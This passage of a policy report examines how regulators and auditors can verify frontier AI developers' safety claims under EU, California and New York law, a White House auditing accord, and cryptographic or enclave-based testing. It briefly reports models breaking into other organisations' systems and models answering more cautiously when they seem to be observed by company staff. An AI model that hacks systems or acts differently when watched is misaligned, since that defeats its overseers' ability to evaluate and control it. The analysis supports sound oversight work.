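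When outside evaluators take part, the Code requires better conditions for them than many have had. The company must give them adequate time, computing power and access, including, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It may not store or analyse their test runs without their permission.

### Demanding documents and testing the model

Two articles of the AI Act let officials seek information beyond the developer's report. Article 91, as published on the European Commission's website, lets the Commission demand a company's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. The demand must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because without reliable information the AI Office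 can't judge whether a company is meeting its obligations.

Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can use this power if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

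The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the systems that run it and every level of access that the company's employees have. Officials can also make the company switch off logging that would record what they do. With those logs, a company could see the tests and might train its next model to pass them.

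When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must take into account any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against METR, which made access agreements with several developers in 2026. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but if the Commission applied the rule strictly, it would exclude some of the people best able to do the work.

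The regulation covers access to the model but not a search of the company's files, so the AI Office still depends largely on what the developer sends in reply to an Article 91 request for records of past tests. FDA inspectors, by contrast, can compare a drug company's data with the original medical records at a clinic.

### How the EU has used its powers

The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*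 (2026) reported that they went to dozens of companies.

The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about incidents that summer in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. It had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents.

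Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. By early December, however, the Commission did not appear to have tested a model under Article 92 or fined a developer. This fits its stated approach of starting with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and using formal powers if those fall short. Four months is also a short time for a new regulator. But nobody yet knows how long an Article 92 test would take or how well the AI Office would carry it out.

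### What California requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The full text is in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

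Each of these companies must publish and follow a framework that describes how it identifies dangerous abilities, reduces the risks and uses outside assessors. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require outside evaluation. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

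SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally, for which the EU Code requires no Model Report until they go on the market. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law requires the Office to review companies' reports of serious incidents but not these summaries, and it gives the Office no power to demand the evidence behind them.

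The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim may still break the law. Only the Attorney General can sue a large developer for violations, for up to $1 million each.

Officials have little power to inspect developers themselves, so they rely heavily on the company's staff to report problems. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or respond to the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with it. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken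 the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 itself also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. An employee who contradicted the company's answers in an interview with METR, for example, would be safer if they also told the Attorney General.

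In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code considered whistleblower protection inadequate and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for whistleblowers.

### New York's final version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

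The amendments brought the law much closer to California's. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers must publish and follow a risk framework, file disclosures with the state and report safety incidents. The original law allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments cut both limits by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million, according to MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

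New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. California's Office of Emergency Services can make rules under SB 53 only to accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incidents. The New York office may therefore be able to specify what a useful report contains, although much will depend on its staff and on how broadly it interprets its authority.

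Both state laws could also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes.

### A report with a missing test

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can break into computer networks on its own. The developer then releases a model and says in its report that the hacking risk is acceptable, but gives no result for that test.

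In the EU, an official should notice the gap, because hacking is one of four risks every signatory of the Code must assess. The official could raise it informally and then demand the result under Article 91. If the developer admitted it had never run the test, the AI Office could run one under Article 92. It could then require better safeguards or have the model withdrawn. In an urgent case, the Commission could temporarily keep the model off the market if it appeared to break the law, even before opening formal proceedings. But all this could take months, and the model would normally stay on sale in the meantime.

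In California, the official could ask for the result, but SB 53 does not require the developer to answer. The Attorney General could sue the developer for failing to follow its own framework and use the lawsuit to obtain records. If the developer had never promised the test in its framework, it might have broken no rule, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the law might not apply when a developer leaves out a test of how much its model helps a human hacker. The EU Code covers both attacks by the model itself and help to human hackers.

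New York would take no action over a report published in December 2026. From January 2027, the Attorney General could probably bring much the same case as in California, and the new office could consider a rule requiring such results in future reports.

| Response to the missing test | EU | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand the result | Yes, with fines for refusal | No power under SB 53 outside a lawsuit | Depends on the new office's rules |
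| Test the model | Yes, under Article 92 | No | No apparent power |
| Take the model off the market | Yes | No | No apparent power |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### When a fine deters a false statement

A developer might falsely claim that it ran the test and the model passed. If it cares only about money, a fine will deter it when the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds what it would gain from the lie.

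The Code treats 20 business days as enough time for most tests, so skipping a test might bring a release forward by about a month. Suppose the developer has annual revenue of $10 billion and would make an extra $40 million in profit from that month. The EU's maximum fine would be $300 million under the European Commission's text of Article 101.

| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine with a 10% chance of being caught | Chance of being caught needed to deter the lie |
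|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $100,000 | None is high enough |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | $100,000 | None is high enough |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | $300,000 | None is high enough |
| EU | $300 million | $30 million | More than 13% |

California's $1 million fine, about 53 minutes of this company's revenue, would be too small to outweigh the gain from lying even if the state caught every lie. A court might count several false statements as separate violations, but with a 10% chance of being caught, it would take more than 400 violations for the expected fines to outweigh the gain.

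The EU's maximum fine equals about 11 days of revenue for any company with an annual turnover above €500 million. That is large enough to matter, but the Commission must keep fines proportionate and may impose far less. If it fined the developer $100 million, it would have to catch more than 40% of such lies to deter them.

A company that lies also risks losing customers and investors. If exposure cost the developer another $500 million in this way, a chance of being caught of more than 8% in California, or 5% in the EU, would be enough to deter it from lying. In California, nearly all of that deterrent would come from the lost business and investment. The state contributes mainly by making exposure more likely, and its whistleblower rules probably do more for this than its fine.

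Suppose 20 employees know that a reported test never took place, and each has a 1% chance of disclosing this. If they decide independently, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one will rises to 64%. These figures are probably too high, because colleagues influence each other and those who fear the same manager may all stay silent. Even so, a company with a small, loyal safety team may be harder to police than one with a large team.

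### Whether disclosure is enough for now

California's legislature found that the leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some reported too little or too inconsistently. It concluded that mandatory, standardised reports would give the government and the public timely information without burdening smaller companies. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* makes a similar case for the summaries that signatories of the Code must publish. It points out that several companies had released no safety framework at all, and that many of the documents released with new models omitted safety tests.

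There is a good argument for compulsory reports. They cost little compared with government testing, let outsiders compare companies, and make a missing result more suspicious. Regulators who don't yet know which tests are worth requiring can also learn from what companies do.

Critics reply that officials who can't test a model have little way of knowing whether its report is right. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the US advocacy group ARI, argues that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Each can expose a lie but is much less likely to reveal that an honest test was too weak.

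The critics are right about clean reports, because a ban on false statements does not prevent weak tests. In the first section's example, the developer was fully candid, but its test caught only 40% of dangerous models, so a clean report still left a 14% chance of danger. Meta's 2024 hacking tests were also weak. Meta reported them accurately but ran them without the tools a real attacker would have. Under SB 53, a company could probably publish such results without penalty. The EU Code requires testers to match the methods of likely attackers, but an official needs considerable skill to judge whether they have done so.

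The AI Office may not have enough people with that skill. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They praised its existing staff but said that nobody had the job of following the latest developments in AI. They recommended UK AISI as the model for recruitment. UK AISI has experienced testers, but it has no law to enforce and no right to see the models. EU law does provide that right, though the EU has yet to show that it can use it.

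A regulator wouldn't need to repeat every test to make developers more careful. If it retested one report in five, chosen at random, and detected 80% of the false reports it retested, a developer that lied would have a 16% chance of being caught. That is just above the 13% needed for the EU's maximum fine to deter the lie in the example. The retests would also find some honest mistakes. But Article 92 doesn't clearly provide for random checks, so the AI Office would have to present them as investigations of systemic risk, or the EU would have to amend the Act.

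## Outside auditors under the White House accord

The EU has given its own officials the power to check developers' reports, whereas the White House has asked developers to hire outsiders to do so. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI.

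*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks that the companies agreed to set up. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. An internal team confirms that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

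### What the companies have agreed

The accord contained no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some dates, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

| Matter | What the companies have agreed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | An external auditor by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, and what counts as independent |
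| Standards | Minimum internal standards for their own controls by 31 January 2027 | The standard for the audit itself |
| Access | Nothing specific | Which models, records and staff the auditor can see |
| Timing | No completion date | When the auditor must finish, and whether it must repeat the work |
| Findings | Reports to a board committee, which they aim to convene by 31 January 2027 | Whether the public or any government sees them |
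| Penalties | None | Whether a later law will add some |

A company may hire its auditor a month before it has written down the standards its controls should meet, and its board committee may meet before the auditor has anything to report. The advantage of hiring early is that the auditor can watch the company design its controls. But an auditor who helps to improve a control may be reluctant to condemn it later.

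The auditor's job has also become less clear. In September, it was to assess whether the controls worked. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a December White House statement under which the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Suppose a developer requires senior staff to review any model that scores above 50% on a hacking test. An auditor of controls would check that the reviews took place, while an auditor of model safety would also have to ask whether 50% was a sensible threshold and whether the test drew out the model's full ability.

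A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord. But if it falsely announced that an auditor had approved its controls, California might treat the announcement as a misleading statement under SB 53. The audits may also help regulators outside the accord. The EU's AI Office, for example, could probably demand an auditor's full report under Article 91.

### The auditors chosen so far

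By early December, Anthropic had named several outside evaluators but had not made clear which would be its auditor under the accord. The other five companies did not appear to have named an auditor.

Anthropic's largest arrangement is with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic described it in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published 11 days before the accord. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. The evaluators will attack models to find weaknesses, test safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. They will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to do this. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should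 report it.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or a government, but neither kind of funding exists yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

In October Anthropic announced that it was also working with METR and with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. METR takes no fee but receives free tokens. Anthropic has apparently not disclosed whether or how it pays SecureBio.

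In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. It is unclear whether Accenture meets this standard. Accenture had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be less than 0.3% of that. But the same sum could be a large share of Faculty's income, which may matter more to the managers who sign the evaluation. Accenture's programmers also use Claude Code, and the firm earns fees by helping clients adopt AI, so a damning report on Claude could cost it more than Anthropic's fee.

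METR has no consulting business to protect, but *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR would fail the independence rules that bind accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. SE Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at will. This criticism appeared in September, before METR reported that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold. METR's social ties evidently did not stop it from publishing that awkward finding, but it still has no right to stay if Anthropic wants it to leave.

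Working inside a company could make auditors' ties to it closer. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he warns that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Auditors could reduce this risk by interviewing staff often while working elsewhere, and by rotating their own people.

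Models may also respond differently to insiders. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. When the user seemed to be an AI company employee, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. The effects were small on average, but an auditor with an employee's account should probably repeat some tests from an ordinary customer's account.

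### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale that would let readers compare audits as different as these. Like the accountants' reasonable and limited assurance, its AI Assurance Levels (AALs) tie confidence in a conclusion to the work done to reach it. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on the company's word.

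| Level | What the auditor examines | What it takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular AI system | Much of the information the company provides | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Fewer of the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
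| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Less again, though serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same full range | Little enough to rule out any deception that would matter | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues rate the best current practice at only level 1 because most outside assessments use public information and products. Developers that share more usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An auditor under such a contract can report on the system it received but has little basis for judging the rest of the company. In its 2025 sabotage review, for example, METR accepted many of Anthropic's claims on good faith.

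At level 2, the auditor would look at how the company makes safety decisions, protects its models from theft and uses them internally. The auditor would need to interview staff and see governance records and information on training and computing power. By comparing these sources, the auditor may notice a contradiction that a reader of a polished report would miss. For example, if managers claim that a safety team can delay a release, the auditor can ask the team when it last did so and look for the decision in the minutes.

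To reach level 4, an auditor would have to rule out serious deception. It would need to know that the company had no unreported models, that the logs were complete and that the model tested was the one in use. More interviews and documents would not establish this, because the company controls the computers that hold nearly all of the evidence, and records that agree with each other can all be false, as they were at Wirecard.

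Companies also have good reason to limit an auditor's access, since a thief who took over the auditor's account could steal a model. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share. With AI summaries, the auditor would again be relying on secondhand evidence, especially if the developer's own model wrote them, and would need to check a random sample against the originals.

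Levels 3 and 4 also require organisations with enough qualified people to examine a whole company, and none exist yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend funding research into the missing methods and having the leading developers pilot them.

Each audit's conclusion would also remain valid for only a limited time. A developer can change a model or the software around it within days, so auditors would state the conditions their conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions no longer held. Auditors would review matters that change slowly, such as governance, periodically and conduct new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Automated checks would monitor for changes between reviews.

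### Where an audit under the accord would fall

The accord sets no minimum access for auditors, so it doesn't guarantee that an audit will reach any particular level. A developer could keep its promise to hire an auditor by having a firm read its written procedures and interview a few managers. That audit would fall short of level 1 because the firm would not have tested a model.

In one respect the accord is closer to level 2, because it asks the auditor to assess a company's controls during training as well as after release. That could include models the company uses only internally. But Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models and user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Mascellino describes the accord's main subjects as dangerous abilities, alignment and models that break into other systems. An auditor could satisfy the accord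 without checking whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the model.

METR's autumn assessment drew on staff interviews and internal records, so it probably came close to level 2 on the question it examined, although Anthropic could redact the report. If Anthropic counted similar work as its audit under the accord, the result would deserve much more weight than a review of another company's written procedures. Both companies could still say they had been audited under the accord.

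### Who should check the auditors

The six companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Unless someone else sets these standards, the companies under audit will write them.

Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls and then issues a favourable report on them. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent review of auditors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation, in which an outside body certifies that a firm is competent and impartial.

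Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from such a rule. The gap she describes is real whatever her motives, but her remedy needs more scrutiny. Accreditation would favour established firms with the staff and paperwork to obtain it, perhaps over small nonprofits with more experience of testing advanced models.

Brundage and colleagues also propose accreditation, with several tiers and a separate endorsement for each specialty, so a firm could qualify to audit biological risks but not hacking risks. They would add a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American audit regulator. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke a firm's accreditation for poor work.

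Some of their co-authors would benefit too. Several come from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate models, or from UL Solutions, which sells testing and certification. Two others work for the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which recently joined the main American accountants' association in offering a combined examination and certification of AI agents, with quarterly retesting. Their experience makes the proposal better informed, but a government should also hear from people who would not sell audits under it.

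Accreditation alone would do too little, because it mostly checks a firm before it starts work. Firms that audit American listed companies must register with the PCAOB, yet its inspectors still find many opinions with too little evidence behind them. An inspector of AI audits would need to read the auditors' files and repeat some of their tests. Developers' contracts would have to allow this, and developers would be much easier to persuade before the auditors start than after a disputed report.

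An inspector would also compete with the auditors for the same scarce experts. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a specialist for every role on the development team. Under the accord, several developers hire at once, and a contract with any of them could count against an expert who later wanted to test models for the European Commission. The accord could therefore make it harder for the EU to find qualified testers.

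### How to pay auditors

An inspector can punish a lenient auditor, but it does not remove the auditor's reason to please the client that pays it.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and people who move between developers and auditors to observe a cooling-off period. They also want standard terms of engagement so that developers can't shop for a favourable auditor. Shopping can work even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a developer has a serious weakness that each auditor has an 80% chance of finding. If an independent body assigns the auditor, the weakness goes unnoticed 20% of the time. If the developer can get private preliminary opinions from five auditors and hire one that finds nothing, it has a 67% chance of a clean report, provided the auditors' errors are independent.

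Anthropic says it would prefer pooled funding. Developers could contribute according to their revenue, and an independent body could assign auditors and pay them a fixed fee. The pollution experiment in Gujarat supports this approach, but much would depend on who controlled the fund. If the six companies appointed its managers, auditors would depend on the whole industry instead of one client, and might be even less willing to criticise a practice that all six shared.

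A government could pay for audits from general taxation, which would end auditors' dependence on developers. But a government that wants its own companies to lead the world in AI may not welcome a damaging report either. Insurers could also pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a danger. That would work best for ordinary accidents, because the losses from a catastrophe could exceed any policy, leaving the insurer little reason to pay for an audit of that risk.

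### Whether to start without a law

Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. A voluntary start has practical advantages. The companies set a hiring deadline only three months after signing the accord, and a law would probably have taken longer. Nobody yet knows how best to audit a frontier developer, so a detailed law passed now might lock in a weak method. If the companies try different arrangements, legislators can see which ones find problems.

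Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord leaves open the possibility of later legislation and that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. In the meantime, public deadlines put some pressure on the companies. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the December meeting "adds heft to the agreement".

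But legislators can learn from these experiments only if the companies disclose what their auditors did. Open Magazine reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. Without disclosure, a weak audit could inspire that confidence as easily as a strong one.

Letting developers choose their own auditors could do considerable harm. Suppose 200 of 1,000 developers have a serious weakness. A rigorous audit finds 80% of such weaknesses, a cursory audit finds 20%, and neither raises false alarms. Developers with something to hide mostly choose the cursory audit, so 160 of the 200 flawed developers use it, compared with 340 of the 800 sound ones.

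| Audit | Flawed clients | Sound clients | Clean reports | Flawed developers among those with clean reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 40 | 460 | 468 | 8 (2%) |
| Cursory | 160 | 340 | 468 | 128 (27%) |

A regulator who could not tell the audits apart would see 936 clean reports, about 15% of them for developers with a serious weakness. Anyone who assumed they all came from rigorous audits would underestimate that share roughly ninefold. Even after a clean report, the cursory audit's clients would be more likely to have a serious weakness than a developer picked at random before any audit.

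Uncertainty about the terms of these audits is a good reason to set minimum terms early, but a weak reason to stop the audits until a full standard exists. The companies could remove much of that uncertainty by publishing each auditor's contract before work begins, including the fee, the scope, the access and any right to edit or block the report. Until they do, regulators should not relax any safeguard solely because a company has passed an audit under the accord.

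## Technical proof of results: attestation, cryptographic proofs and escrowed access

An auditor who works inside a developer still gets most of its evidence from computers that the developer controls. This is a major reason nobody can yet audit at AAL-4, the highest assurance level. Several newer techniques let outsiders check particular facts, such as which model was tested and whether anyone changed the test plan afterwards, without relying on the developer's records.

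Most of these techniques use hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. An official who recorded the hash of a model's weights in January can therefore tell whether a file received in June contains exactly the same weights.

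### Running the test inside protected hardware

Some processors can create a secure enclave, an area of memory that the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip uses a secret key from the factory to sign an attestation, which in computing is a statement of which program is running, not an auditor's signed professional opinion. Anyone can check the chip's signature against certificates that the manufacturer publishes.

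Suppose an auditor has 500 secret questions that test whether a model will help someone make a poison. The auditor won't show them to the developer, who could train the model on them, and the developer won't hand over the weights. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for this situation:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the questions and on the code that marks the answers.
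2. An enclave starts and signs an attestation. The developer and the auditor each check that it is running the software they expect.
3. The developer sends the model and the auditor sends the test, both encrypted so that only the enclave can open them.
4. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the code.
5. The signed statement goes into a public log.

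Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in an Amazon enclave that had no GPU. The model produced fewer than 2 tokens a second, compared with about 200 on a GPU outside an enclave. By their prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. Running without a GPU raised the cost about 22 times, and the enclave then roughly doubled it.

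They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version on the GPU. An enclave can do the compression and sign a statement that the compressed version came from the full one, but the statement doesn't show that the two behave alike.

Enclaves that include a GPU avoid most of the slowdown. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) puts their slowdown at less than 5%, a figure that comes from a 2023 publication rather than from the paper's own pilot. The pilot used such an enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on part of a private safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and on a private set of prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute about content that would be harmful in that country. Trask, Messing and colleagues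 believe this was the first time one organisation's valuable secret model was tested in this way on another's secret test. An earlier pilot with UK AISI and Anthropic, in 2024, used five rows of a biology dataset and GPT-2, a model from 2019, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

The Gemini pilot used a single GPU, so it doesn't show that the method is ready for the largest models, which need several and worry regulators most.

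Both sides need to know what the software in the enclave does, since a program that secretly sent the questions to the developer could still receive a valid attestation. Trask and colleagues therefore rely on public code that anyone can rebuild and hash. If the enclave runs different code, the hash in the attestation won't match, and a single honest person who checks it can expose the substitution. A developer can still hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

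Trask and colleagues do not claim to have removed the need for trust. The company that runs the computer would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to break the protection deliberately. In their pilot, Google owned the model and also ran the cloud service, so of these parties only the chip makers were independent of the developer. A regulator would do better to require that tests run on another company's cloud.

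Mistakes are probably a more common danger than collusion. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes recent break-ins at two companies that use enclaves to keep customers' prompts private. At one, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At the other, the hardware worked, but the attacker exploited flawed software inside the enclave. Volunteers had reviewed that software and missed crucial steps in the attack. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, also overlooked a weakness in a third company's encryption. None of these systems was running a safety test, but an official who relies on an attestation depends on the same kind of review.

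### Proving a calculation without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers they used. For a language model, the developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes one set of weights. The developer then runs the model on a prompt and produces a proof that those weights gave that reply. The checker needs only the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof.

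Many proof systems let a checker verify a huge calculation without repeating it. They turn the calculation into a polynomial, an expression such as x³ + 2x + 5, so that any error produces a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than one million points. If the checker compares them at a point chosen at random from 10^18 possibilities, the chance of missing an error is at most one in a trillion. Other steps in the proof keep the model's weights hidden and stop the prover from choosing its answers after it knows the point.

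In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) showed how to combine such proofs into a certificate that a model with secret weights had achieved a stated score on a public test. The obstacle was computing time. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that the best zero-knowledge methods for language models were still thousands of times slower than running the models normally.

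In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which sharply reduced proving time. Anthropic and its academic partners tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens on one H100 GPU when it handles requests in batches. Part of the gain comes from proving only the roughly 17 billion parameters the model uses for each token, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026).

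The provider spends 39 minutes making the commitment, which then covers about 16 million requests. Each proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. For a test of 500 questions at 1,024 tokens each, the developer would need about 78 minutes on one GPU to produce the proofs. The regulator would download 9.4 gigabytes and spend about 2.4 hours checking them. This is practical for a short test but not for all of a company's traffic, because proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model.

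The method can't yet handle many of the tests that matter most. It covers at most 1,024 tokens per request, while an AI agent trying to break into a network may use far more. It also covers only replies in which the model always picks its most likely next token, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) points out. With that setting, ten attempts at the same task all give the same answer, so a regulator couldn't use them to measure how often a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts.

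Zero-knowledge proofs protect the developer's weights but not the auditor's questions, which the developer sees because it runs the model and makes the proof. An auditor with secret questions should therefore use an enclave or be prepared to discard them after one use.

Someone who checks a result with FlashProve has to trust the checking software, but not the chip maker or the developer. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic wrote part of that software as machine-checked proofs but won't guarantee that the paper, the formal protocol and the working code all match. A fault in the program that makes the proofs matters less to the regulator, since sound checking software would still reject a false claim, but it might leak information about the weights, which could matter a great deal to the developer.

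*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) raises a more basic objection. FlashProve proves the work of a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while companies serve versions that use rounded decimals. Their outputs can diverge over a long reply, so an honest provider may be unable to prove the reply its customer received. Song also objects to enclaves because they require certain kinds of chip and trust in the chip maker.

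Song's own system checks the model as the company actually runs it, but samples only some of the steps. If a fraction *f* of the steps is wrong and the checker samples *k* of them at random, the chance of catching an error is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. A provider that swaps in a different model gets nearly every step wrong, so a few samples expose it. If only 1% of the steps are wrong, 100 samples catch an error 63% of the time. At its default setting, the system can accept a reply even if the provider skipped almost half the computation. Lowering that limit to 10% means a proof takes about 6.6 times the resources. The largest model for which Song reports a full-strength proof has 0.6 billion parameters, although parts of the system have run on larger ones.

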